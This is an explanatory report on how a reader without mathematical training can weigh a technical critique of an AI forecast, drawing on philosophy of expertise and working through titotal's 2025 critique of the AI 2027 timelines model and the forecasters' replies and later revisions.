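# How to judge a technical critique in AI safety when you cannot check its mathematics

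## The problem of judging experts one cannot check

Arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on formal models, which are equations or computer code that turn stated assumptions into a result such as a date or a probability. Specialists disagree about these models in public, and most readers cannot tell who is right. Typically, one person has published a forecast of when AI systems will do a certain kind of work, and another has gone through the code and thinks the forecast deserves no weight. Both seem competent, and the reader cannot follow either one's equations. The reader may still have to make a decision based on the answer, such as what to fund or what career to choose.

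In this report, a lay reader is someone who cannot check the mathematics or code behind an argument, and a specialist is someone trained in the skill a claim requires. Who counts as which depends on the claim, so a mathematics professor can be a lay reader of many claims in an AI forecast.

### What a formal model consists of

A formal model starts from assumptions, which are claims about the world that the modeller takes as given. Its structure is the set of equations that relate its quantities. Its parameters are the numbers the modeller feeds in, some measured and some guessed. The headline result is the conclusion that readers take away from the model's output, usually a single date or probability.

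A toy forecast with invented numbers shows how assumptions, structure, parameter and result fit together. Researchers often describe an AI system's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate (50% or 80%). Suppose the horizon is one hour today, and a modeller wants to know when it will reach 128 hours, a little over three working weeks. The modeller assumes that the horizon will keep doubling at a steady pace and that success on test tasks carries over to real work. The structure is one equation, in which the time needed equals the number of doublings multiplied by the months per doubling. Going from 1 hour to 128 takes seven doublings, so if the parameter is six months per doubling, the result is 42 months.

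A critic can raise several different kinds of objection to this forecast. The doubling time might really be four months, which would reduce the answer to 28 months. Each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before, which forecasters call superexponential growth. The structure of the calculation would then be wrong, and seven doublings starting at six months would take about 31 months. Or the test tasks might be much tidier than real work. The arithmetic would then be correct, but the 42 months would still be no guide to when AI systems will do three weeks of a person's job. Real forecasts are larger, and many replace each single number with a range, draw from the ranges thousands of times and report the spread of results.

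To check such a model in full, someone would have to compare its assumptions with the evidence about AI systems, work out whether the equations follow from those assumptions, trace each parameter to its origin, read the code, rerun it with other inputs and compare the output with events. Pronskikh (2019), in *Computer Modeling and Simulation*, distinguishes verification, which mostly concerns whether the code represents the model correctly, from validation, which concerns the model's relation to the real world and to its intended use. A program can pass verification but fail validation, as the toy forecast would if it correctly computed 42 months from a false assumption. Pronskikh adds that complex simulations are generally opaque even to the people who work with them, so that the Duhem problem can arise, in which a mismatch between a result and an observation does not by itself show which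 component is at fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, sanctioning a simulation also takes much effort and expertise "from a motley set of domains".

### Three competences

At least three kinds of expertise matter for AI forecasts. Someone skilled in mathematical modelling can tell whether equations follow from assumptions and whether code does what its author intended. Someone who knows machine learning understands how developers train AI systems, what the tests measure and which assumptions about progress are plausible. Someone with good forecasting judgement can put probabilities on uncertain events, which includes deciding how far to trust a trend, how wide a range to leave and when to expect a surprise. Public disputes mix all three, as the 2025 dispute over the timelines model behind AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress,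 did.

One person rarely has all the expertise needed to judge a technical critique. A computational physicist may see that an equation behaves absurdly for some inputs, but know no more than anyone else about whether AI systems will soon speed up AI research. An engineer who trains large models may never have fitted a growth curve. A forecaster with an excellent record may be unable to read the code.

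Grundmann, in *Experts*, treats it as uncontroversial that expertise belongs to a domain, sometimes to one highly specific task. He notes that mathematicians have helped biology, psychology and economics make enormous progress without being experts in any of them. So an outsider can be right about the mathematics of a forecast while being a novice in its subject. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and says that an expert in one domain may be a novice in another even when the two are close. Someone who can reliably assess how viruses evolve will typically lack the competence to say whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs.

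Forecasting judgement is the skill that readers most easily credit to the wrong people, because it seems to come with knowledge of the subject. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi reads the empirical evidence as showing that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novice judgements, or even than chance, and that experts fall for much the same cognitive biases. That is a sweeping conclusion, but it concerns only judgement under uncertainty. Even if it is right, readers have as much reason as before to trust a modeller's word on a derivation, though less reason to trust a machine learning researcher's hunch about a date five years off.

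### Why trust is unavoidable

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that a reader who cannot check a result can still have good reasons to believe it. Suppose that person A has evidence for a proposition, and that person B has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. On Hardwig's account, B then has good reasons to believe the proposition too, even if B has not done the inquiry, could never learn to do it, cannot weigh A's evidence and perhaps does not understand it. Hardwig, who could not master freshman calculus, believes in relativity on this basis.

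He admits that this is an odd kind of reason, because B's grounds support the claim that A knows the subject but add nothing to the case for the proposition itself. A chain of trust can run through several people, with B relying on C's opinion of A, but it has to end with someone who holds the evidence. He argues that we should accept such reasons anyway, because the alternative is absurd. A complex culture contains far more knowledge than any one member can learn. If the only rational beliefs were those people had checked themselves, people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew.

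Specialists have the same problem. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then divided the analysis, measuring 300,000 events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in their own paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the revisions to theory that the result might require, and most theoreticians could not have run the experiment. On this picture, experts are often laymen within their own field. A forecaster who takes a growth rate from someone else's measurements is in the same position.

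Hardwig grants that when experts disagree, the layman has no method for deciding between them, so his account doesn't give the reader of an AI dispute the help they need. The layman can suspend belief or, if he cannot, form a belief on "some admittedly nonrational basis". He may discount an expert who lies or has a stake in the outcome, and may be able to rank experts and follow the best, though the best sometimes disagree too.

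### Goldman's two-expert problem

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a lay person can justifiably find one of two rival experts more credible while remaining a lay person. He calls this the "novice/2-experts problem". The novice either has no opinions in the field or does not trust them enough to use them. Scientists judging a colleague face a different problem, because they can compare the colleague's claims with what they know themselves.

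Goldman's model for an answer is the juror. A juror did not see the crime, and hears two witnesses contradict each other. The juror can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good each one's eyesight is. Goldman looks for counterparts to these checks among intellectual experts, and lists five sources of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts present for their own views and against their rivals';
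- agreement by other experts with one side or the other;
- appraisals of the two by "meta-experts", that is, people who assess expertise, including the appraisals that formal credentials reflect;
- the experts' interests and biases in the matter;
- the experts' past record.

A novice can learn only a limited amount from the experts' arguments. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if others can too. Experts' premises are mostly esoteric, so a novice can seldom get from premises to conclusion unaided and has to infer indirectly which expert knows more. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, the likeliest explanation may be that the first knows more. Goldman considers this inference delicate, because a good debater can give the same impression.

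Agreement and credentials both depend on other people's judgments, which raises the question of whether those people reached their views independently. An expert's interests are often easier to discover than anything else on the list. Goldman thinks the past record is perhaps the best source. Grundmann thinks records help only in disciplines that make predictions outsiders can check, and he treats agreement among scientists as the main guide. Goldman's view fits AI forecasts better, because outsiders can eventually check a dated forecast, while a new model may have no settled body of specialist opinion around it.

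### Odds and the likelihood ratio

None of the five sources settles a dispute, so a reader needs some way to express how far each should move a belief. Odds make this easy. The odds on a claim are the chance that it is true set against the chance that it is false: a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 75% is 3 to 1. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule for combining them is one multiplication:

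new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a critic claims that a forecast's code contains a serious error, and the reader starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1. The forecasters then rewrite that part of the code without defending it. The reader guesses that they would do this 60% of the time if there were a serious error and 20% of the time if there were none, since people also tidy code for other reasons. The rewrite is therefore three times as likely if the error is real, so the odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. With the same evidence, a reader who started at odds of 1 to 4 (20%) would reach 3 to 4, or about 43%.

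Goldman uses this ratio to show when a second expert's agreement counts as evidence. If the second expert would follow the first just as readily when the claim is false as when it is true, the agreement has a ratio of 1, so multiplying by it changes nothing. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea, but denies that the principle Goldman invokes holds in general and thinks the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The multiplication rule does not depend on which of them is right.

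### The sceptical challenge

The arithmetic is sound, but the 60% and the 20% were guesses about how programmers behave, and a lay reader may have no good basis for them. Plato raised this difficulty in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. If only a doctor can tell, the people who need the answer cannot get it. Hardwig thought that a layman who asks the right questions could expose only a few obvious quacks.

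Levy challenges each of Goldman's sources of evidence. Smooth rebuttals show familiarity with the subject and rhetorical skill, but an industry's hired advocate may have plenty of both. Agreement counts only if it is suitably independent, yet scientists rely on one another constantly, and only an insider can tell how much reliance is healthy in a given subfield. Anyone who turns to meta-experts must decide which of them to trust. In a lasting dispute, both camps can show impressive credentials, each accuses the other of having a stake, and the two often disagree about which past predictions came true. Because both sides display the same signs, each sign has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Levy suspects that this is no accident, because where track records are easy to read, people have usually read them already and the dispute has ended.

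He concludes that Goldman's criteria let people extend trust they already have, say from a university to its graduates, but cannot justify that initial trust. Someone who trusts the wrong institutions can apply the criteria conscientiously and end up more mistaken. Newspapers do not easily solve this problem. Some of the experts consulted for the Reuters Institute's *A new vocabulary for journalism’s growing problem with expertise* hold that journalists usually cannot assess technical claims directly either, and rely instead on judgements of credibility and authority.

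The general reply to the sceptic is that a lay person can recognise some signs of reliability without having the expertise. Goldman's best example is a prediction that anyone can eventually check. In 2000, only someone with specialist knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anybody outdoors there on that day will know the answer. If a person keeps getting such questions right beforehand, an onlooker can see, without learning any astronomy, that this person has some way of knowing that others lack. Luck is a poor explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one drug out of thousands and the patient recovers. The lay person can then extend trust from people who have passed such tests to those they train or vouch for, and this time the trust starts from something the lay person saw.

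Levy has an answer to this, but it covers only some claims. A driver can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing, and much expert advice resembles the second judgement.

Signs that an expert is unreliable give a lay person some help. Grundmann lists fraud, cherry-picked evidence, misrepresentation of an opponent's argument and a stake in the outcome, and holds that a lay person who finds such things should stop following that expert. A reader can sometimes catch a critic misquoting a forecast without solving any of its equations. Finding no such signs is weak evidence of reliability, because honest and impartial people can be incompetent. For positive evidence, Grundmann relies on science as an institution. If it selects its members properly and most of them agree, Grundmann argues, the lay person should accept their view. This works for climate change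 but helps little with a forecast that only a handful of specialists have examined.

Goldman called his own conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom", and Levy's argument, though strong, does not justify much more pessimism than that. It applies most strongly to a lay reader who tries to decide a whole dispute at once. Levy allows that judging between rival answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one, since the judge can build on whatever the contending experts already accept. Two modellers who disagree about a forecast may agree on most of its equations. Their remaining disagreements may include a few claims that can be checked without mathematics, such as whether a number appears in the source that one of them cites for it.

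## Finding out what the dispute is about

A lay reader can start on a long critique by breaking it into separate claims and asking whether each one, if correct, would change the main result. If a claim would leave the result unchanged even if correct, the reader can make a decision without settling it.

The dispute over AI 2027 shows how this works. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story in which AI far surpasses people at every mental task by the end of 2027. It came with research supplements and code, and almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. One of the supplements forecast when AI would be able to take over coding. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a critique of that supplement that was nearly as long as the supplement. He says he is "certainly no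 expert" on AI but knows computational modelling. Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters behind the supplement's model, looked over the critique for factual errors before it came out.

### What the model calculates

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. They define this as an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, each working at that speed, with 5% of its computing budget. The definition does not include deciding which experiments to run.

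Their simpler method extends a trend found by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which time horizons on a set of software tasks were growing exponentially. Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and assumed that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Each then guessed how long the horizon would have to be for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's middle estimate was 1.5 months of work, and Lifland's was 10 years because he allowed for how METR's tasks differ from real work.

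Lifland gave a 45% probability to steady doubling, which they called the exponential case, and Jurkovic gave it 50%. For a superexponential case, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, Lifland gave 45% and Jurkovic 40%. Both gave the remaining 10% to a case in which the doublings slow down.

Jurkovic's and Lifland's thresholds differ by a factor of 80, which puts them 28 months apart if growth is exponential but only about 8 months apart if it is superexponential. At 2,000 working hours a year, it takes about 10 doublings to get from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's threshold and a little over 16 to get to Lifland's. In the exponential case, those doublings take 45 and 73 months. In the superexponential case, *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which gives 29 and 37 months.

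The forecasters added about four months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one month because companies may have better systems than they have released. Finally, they allowed for AI helping researchers to build better AI, so that a calendar month produces more than a month of progress at the old rate. The code moves forward one day at a time. It starts with a multiplier of about 1.1 on progress in algorithms and raises it as the simulated AI approaches the superhuman coder, but it does not speed up growth in computing power. The multiplier applies in every case, including the exponential one.

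The forecasters preferred a second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that METR also built. They estimate when an AI will saturate RE-Bench by scoring 1.5, which they take to be about the level of the best human. They then estimate how much longer it will take before AI can reliably do month-long software projects that come with clear instructions and tests. Finally, they add the time needed to cross six more gaps, such as handling very large codebases and working without ready-made tests.

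Most of these gaps are little more than guesses, given in months. Lifland's middle estimates for the six add up to about 25 months, while those of the professional forecasters the authors brought in from FutureSearch add up to about 62. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, by the FutureSearch team, describes an AI that can do realistic tasks of about 500 lines of code, which would take a skilled human about eight hours, and explains why it might still be very far from a superhuman coder.

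Both methods draw their uncertain numbers from ranges, so each gives a spread of dates. These are the median dates for a superhuman coder that Lifland and Jurkovic published:

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon method, April 2025 | 2027 | 2027 | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall view, allowing for outside factors, April 2025 | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
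| Time horizon method, May 2025 update | 2029 | none | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 update | 2030 | none | none |

### Which result is at stake

Readers took different headline results from AI 2027, and an objection can undermine one without affecting another. The title suggests that superhuman AI arrives in 2027. The median, the date by which arrival is 50% likely, was later in most of the April forecasts. The mode, the single most likely date, was closer to 2027. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the most likely. When he and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, replied to titotal, they defended a weaker claim, that superhuman coders by 2027 are "a serious possibility".

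The claim that a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 is a serious possibility is loose enough to survive a lot of correction. The May 2025 versions of the model put the probability at roughly 25% to 40%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought it would stay above 10% even for someone who accepted the rest of the model but was very confident that growth has no superexponential tendency of its own. Either figure could count as a serious possibility. The median arrival date is more useful for judging objections, because a reader can see how far each one would move it.

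Titotal raises four kinds of objection, which take different amounts of mathematics to judge: errors of description, inconsistencies within the model, weakly supported parameters, and a complaint about the standard a forecast should meet before anyone acts on it.

### Errors of description

An error of description occurs when what the authors told the public about the model doesn't match what the code does. You can find most of these errors by reading carefully, without doing any mathematics.

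The best-known example is a graph on the AI 2027 website that showed time horizons rising along a steepening curve, under a heading about why AI 2027 forecasts a superhuman coder in early 2027. Scott Alexander, who wrote the final text of the scenario, referred to a version of the graph as AI 2027's prediction, and Kokotajlo said a newly tested AI system was consistent with it. Titotal could not find the graph in the code. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. The original version also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two earliest systems in METR's data. Lifland confirmed that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. After plotting simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, he agreed that the graph did not represent those runs.

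None of this changes a forecast date, because the simulation never used the graph. But a new AI system that lands on the published curve should not count as a success for the model, because the model did not produce that curve.

The other large error of description concerns RE-Bench. The authors fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, which put saturation in 2026. Titotal looked for this calculation in the simulation and did not find it. The simulation instead used date ranges chosen by the forecasters: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. The fitted curve gave a range of early 2026 to early 2027. Anyone can see that these ranges differ. Confirming that the simulation does not use the curve means searching a program of about 300 lines, which takes some familiarity with code but no advanced mathematics.

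Titotal overreached on this point. He first wrote that the authors had left the saturation dates out of their write-up, and he called this probably its most clear-cut falsehood. He later added a correction saying that the dates were in a table in the RE-Bench section and that he had been looking at a summary further on. He apologised for the word "falsehood", but still holds that the write-up implied that the fitted curve fed into the simulation. The correction removes the charge that the authors hid the numbers, but the curve and the simulation still don't match.

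Even so, the mismatch does not show that the forecast was too early. Lifland's median for saturation was later than the fitted curve's, so using the curve in the simulation would probably have given an earlier date for a superhuman coder.

A third complaint is about the word "exponential". The simulation applies the research speed-up to every case, so even the exponential case becomes superexponential. The published dates already include this effect, but a reader who saw 45% or 50% assigned to exponential growth could easily have thought, wrongly, that about half of the forecast rested on METR's steady trend.

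### Inconsistencies within the model

Some of titotal's objections are that one part of the model conflicts with another, and a reader can follow several of these with simple reasoning. For example, one argument for superexponential growth was that companies had begun to release AI systems sooner after finishing them. Titotal replied that this is evidence against superexponential growth. If the delay shrinks, release dates bunch together and progress looks faster than it is.

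A similar problem affects the second method. The forecasters assumed that the doubling time would have fallen to about three months by the time AI saturates RE-Bench, partly because of superexponential growth. They also used three months in the exponential case, where the doubling time is constant by definition. They used it again when estimating a later gap, although titotal calculates that in the superexponential case the doubling time would have dropped to about 1.2 months by then. He also sees no reason to start the time horizon calculation at a guessed point in the future when METR's data gave a starting point in the present.

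The inconsistency in the research speed-up is harder to see. Titotal ran the formula backwards from 2025, which the authors had not done. On his calculation, it implied that help from AI made AI progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. But in the write-up itself, Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made progress in algorithms 3% to 30% faster. Titotal found that the multiplier at the superhuman coder would have to be only 1.17, a 17% speed-up, to match the past.

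Few lay readers could have found this, since it takes someone who can rerun the code or rearrange its equations. But titotal also reported how much it affected the forecast, which anyone can understand. When he switched off the speed-ups in the original benchmarks-and-gaps model, Lifland's median came out about four years later. This was the largest effect he measured on the authors' preferred method. A reader in June 2025 who could have only one claim checked by a specialist should have chosen this one.

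### Weakly supported parameters

The superexponential case depends on one number, the 10% by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The April model included no range for this number and no explanation of its size. The starting horizon of 15 minutes also had no range, although METR's measurements had wide error bars.

You can find out how well the forecasters supported a number just by reading their parameter table, which has a column for reasons. For superexponential growth, they cited METR's finding that the doubling time was about 3.5 months from 2024, against 7 months over 2019 to 2025, though they noted that this came from few data points. They also suggested that for humans the step from one-month to two-month tasks is smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. Titotal doubts that this holds for AI systems, because they learn from examples and there are far more worked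 examples of short tasks than of long ones. He adds that a recent acceleration does not favour this curve over others, and that another accelerating curve fitted to the same data gives much later dates. Deciding who is right about longer tasks takes knowledge of machine learning, which titotal says he does not have.

How much the parameter matters depends on the method. In the time horizon method it can move the date by years, as the earlier figures of 73 and 37 months show. In benchmarks and gaps it matters much less, because the horizon has less far to grow and the six further gaps take up more of the time. Titotal himself notes this. His criticism of the superexponential curve takes up much of the critique, but the method it weakens most is the one the authors did not prefer.

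Another of titotal's objections would hardly affect the dates even if it were correct. To fit the RE-Bench curve, the authors had to choose a ceiling, the highest score AI could ever reach. They chose 2.0, tried values from 1.75 to 2.25, and found that a change of 0.25 moved the saturation date by about half a year. Titotal pointed out that all these values lie above the target of 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never saturate the benchmark. That is true, but the simulation did not use the fitted curve, so the ceiling could only have mattered by influencing the forecasters' guesses.

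The gap sizes in the second method are also guesses about a technology that does not yet exist. Titotal mostly declined to judge them because he thought doing so was outside his competence, so a large part of the preferred forecast is not in dispute. FutureSearch's longer gap estimates helped put its median in 2032, which shows that other forecasters could reasonably differ by years.

### The standard a forecast should meet

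titotal also has a more general objection to the model. As a physicist, he expects a model to have either strong conceptual support or a good match with existing data before people use it to make decisions, and he thinks this one has neither. He accepts rough models as an exercise but objects to people presenting one as rigorous research, and he reports having seen others base life decisions on this one. He also thinks modellers have to justify any complexity they add, since with so few data points extra parameters can let them quietly build in the answer they want.

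Mathematics can't settle this objection. Two people could agree on every line of the code and still disagree about whether to publish it, or whether a student should change careers because of it. The objection also doesn't imply a later date. Titotal offers no forecast, and says AI 2027 underestimates the uncertainty, even though the range it gives is already huge. If he is right, a reader should take more seriously the chance that the published dates are too early or too late, and prefer plans that would work tolerably across a wide range of dates.

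### What the authors conceded and what they rejected

Lifland wrote the reply on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. They announced that they would pay titotal $500 under a programme of rewards for people who find errors, and they accepted a good deal:

- The publicised graph was not close to a typical run of the model. They apologised and promised to fix this in future communications.
- Shorter release delays were not a reason to expect superexponential growth, and they would remove the argument.
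- The RE-Bench stage fitted badly with the time horizon trend. They thought it plausible that it should not be in the model at all, and explained that it was partly left over from a version built before METR published its time horizons.
- They should have made clear that the exponential case also accelerates, and that they had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgement. They put these failings down to lack of polish and denied any malice.

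They rejected the demand for more validation. They wrote that testing more of the model against data would be good, but was not feasible without leaving out factors that matter a great deal. They also defended adjusting estimates by judgement, which they considered better than feeding a curve mechanically into a simulation. They agreed that the RE-Bench ceiling of 2.0 was a guess, but refused to give any weight to titotal's unconstrained fit, which levelled off at about 0.5 even though reference solutions already scored 1.0.

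Lifland still defended superexponential growth as plausible. He had given it a 45% chance in the April model, and his May update already gave about a 90% chance that growth would become superexponential at some point. He and Kokotajlo conceded that their choice of curve was "fairly arbitrary" and that ideally they would have included uncertainty about it, but they found titotal's alternative less plausible. Titotal had also asked why, in the May update, growth could start exponential and become superexponential later. Lifland answered that the case for acceleration is stronger at long horizons, because going from 100 years to 1,000 years is probably much easier than going from one day to ten.

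They defended publishing their model on the grounds that it was the "least bad" one available. Publishing it let others see where the dates came from, criticise them and build something better.

In their reply, the forecasters did not properly answer titotal's objection about research speed-ups. They wrote that they had not had the chance to look into it deeply and probably would not, because titotal had mostly examined the original model rather than the May update. They added that the speed-up seemed intuitively reasonable to them. They therefore gave the least attention to the claim with the largest measured effect on their preferred forecast.

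The reply first said that the critique was not strong enough to move their overall median significantly. Lifland later crossed this out and added that he now thought it plausible that changes resulting from the critique would move it significantly. He did not withdraw the claim that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. A reader who saw only the first version would have misunderstood his position.

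### What moved the dates afterwards

The first change to the forecast came before titotal's critique, so not every change was a concession to him. Lifland's May 2025 update moved the median from 2027 to 2029 in the time horizon method and from 2028 to 2030 in benchmarks and gaps. It also put a range around the 10% figure. Titotal had written most of his article before he saw the update. In the AXRP interview, Lifland credits an earlier critic, Peter Johnson, with leading him to problems in the model, though Johnson never wrote a long post about them.

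AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) provides the best evidence that the critique itself moved a date. It gives a dated history of the team's median forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland's overall median moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July. He attributes the change to "corrections to our timelines model and downlift", where "downlift" apparently means evidence that AI tools slow people down. Some of those corrections may be titotal's, since Lifland told AXRP that titotal made good points and that the team adjusted the model in response. Others may come from the May update or from Johnson, so titotal's critique could account for anywhere from a little to most of the two-year change.

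A larger revision came in December 2025, when AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both methods with a new model and moved the authors' median for full coding automation three to five years later. They attribute this primarily to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, and say that the modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. An earlier wording of the announcement, preserved in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (elifland, bhalstead and colleagues, 2025), gave the change as about three years and also named the research speed-up as a major reason.

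Lifland explained the main mistake to AXRP. The old model assumed that if AI doubles the speed of research at a given moment, software progress will be twice as fast from then on. This left out the fact that later gains take more work, because researchers make the easier discoveries first. As an example, he imagined AI that made research a million times faster when algorithms were already close to perfect. Progress would still be slow because there would be almost nothing left to find.

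In the same month, Lifland and Jurkovic added a note to the old write-up, reporting a programming error in the speed-up formula. In their example, the multiplier starts at 1.1 and reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, it should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. They estimated that the error shifted the model's median by about nine months.

This error explains titotal's strange result for 2022. The authors meant only the part of the multiplier above 1 to grow. Run backwards, the faulty formula falls towards zero, whereas the intended one falls towards 1 and never below it. With the intended formula, progress in algorithms is at most 10% faster in 2025 than in 2022, which is compatible with Jurkovic's estimate. Titotal had found a symptom of a real bug, although he blamed the authors' choice of equation rather than a coding mistake. Lifland and Jurkovic don't say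 who found the bug, so we don't know whether his critique led them to it.

Titotal deserves credit for identifying the part of the model that later turned out to be most wrong, and for showing how much depended on it. He did not make the argument about easier discoveries that Lifland gives as the main reason for the later dates. The authors did not move closer to his view on superexponential growth. Lifland told AXRP that he gives it a probability of about 90% in the new model, with a wide range for its strength, and he described the original 10% figure as crude.

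The forecasts then moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. These dates are for an "automated coder", which can replace a company's human programmers. This is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder, because it need not be 30 times faster or more numerous, so the dates are not directly comparable with those of April 2025. The update cites new METR data and the rapid progress of coding agents. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. None of these reasons has to do with titotal, and the earlier dates do not refute him,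 because he never claimed that the true date was late.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project again reported slightly earlier dates and changed its method. It now gives less weight to time horizons and most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo puts the uplift at 2 and assumes that the part above 1 doubles every five months. He estimates that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, so the part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The project lists strong disagreement about whether time horizons grow superexponentially as one of the weaknesses of the old approach. Titotal had pressed that point in 2025, but Lifland already knew of other people who disagreed with him about it when he built the first model, so the change can't be credited to titotal alone.

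The table gathers titotal's main claims. Effects are on the median date for a superhuman coder unless it states otherwise.

| Claim | Kind | Status after the reply | Effect on the headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The publicised graph did not come from the model | Description | Conceded, with an apology | None, but an apparent match with new data no longer supports the model |
| The RE-Bench curve fit never entered the simulation | Description | Conceded as poor communication; titotal withdrew the word "falsehood" | Small; using the fit would probably make Lifland's date earlier |
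| The "exponential" case also accelerates | Description | Conceded | None; the published dates already include it |
| Shorter release delays do not support superexponential growth | Inconsistency | Conceded; authors agreed to remove the argument | Small; one reason fewer for the superexponential case |
| The RE-Bench stage clashes with the time horizon trend | Inconsistency | Largely conceded | Unknown; neither side gave a figure |
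| The research speed-up implies an implausible past | Inconsistency | Not properly answered; the authors reported a bug in the formula in December 2025 | About nine months for the bug; about four years if all speed-ups go |
| The 10% shortening per doubling is arbitrary and has no range | Parameter | Choice of curve conceded as fairly arbitrary; the May update had already added a range | Potentially years in the time horizon method, much less in benchmarks and gaps |
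| Superexponential growth gets too much weight | Parameter | Rejected; the May update had already raised Lifland's figure to about 90% | Lower chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, though above 10% by the authors' reckoning |
| The RE-Bench ceiling is a guess | Parameter | Conceded as a guess, but defended as better than no fit | Almost none, because the simulation did not use the fit |
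| The model is too weak to present as rigorous research or to act on | Standard | Rejected; in December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer about their reliance on intuitive judgement | No change of date, but less trust in any date |

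## Checks that need only arithmetic and careful reading

Several of the tests titotal ran on the AI 2027 model need a calculator and patience, but no training in modelling. A lay reader can feed a model absurd inputs, compare its curve with other curves through the same data, change one number at a time, or trace a number to its source. These tests can mislead, most often by making a fault look more damaging than it is.

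### Extreme inputs

Modellers choose equations that give sensible results for the inputs they have in mind. You can find where the results stop being sensible by trying absurd inputs.

In the superexponential case of the time horizon method, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. Let S be the time that infinitely many of them would take. Everything after the first doubling is the same list again with each entry multiplied by 0.9, so

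S = 4.5 + 0.9 × S

Subtracting 0.9 × S from both sides leaves 0.1 × S = 4.5, so S is 45 months. Mathematicians call this kind of sum a geometric series. After *n* doublings, the remaining doublings would take 0.9ⁿ × 45 months, which leaves 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months for the first *n*. This formula gives the 29 and 37 months in the previous section.

This curve reaches an infinite time horizon in 45 months, whatever the starting horizon or the threshold for a superhuman coder. If it starts in April 2025, it gets there in January 2029.

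A Reddit user tried starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and titotal took up the idea. The second figure is 60 billion times the first, so the change adds about 36 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, they would take over 13 years. With shrinking doublings they cost very little, as the times to Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months of work show:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
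|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | about 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | about 46 | over 17 years | just under 45 months |

An AI system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds can do nothing useful, yet on this curve it reaches the threshold only about 15 months later than one that can already do 15-minute tasks.

The full simulation behaves less strangely because it mixes this curve with steady and slowing growth. In the Reddit user's run, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026. Titotal also used the formula to calculate the time horizon in 2030 and got a number with an imaginary part, because after 45 months the formula raises a negative number to a fractional power.

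Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agrees that the nanosecond run shows "something was wrong", and he thinks that playing with a model until it produces a stupid result is a great way to improve it. But he points out that the forecasters fixed the start at 15 minutes and meant their probabilities to apply from there onward. He argues that acceleration should not begin until AI can do tasks that take at least several minutes, because before that a human has to stay involved and saves little time. A model that starts lower would have to phase the acceleration in. He is also untroubled by the infinity, since a model of runaway progress may reasonably break down once progress runs away.

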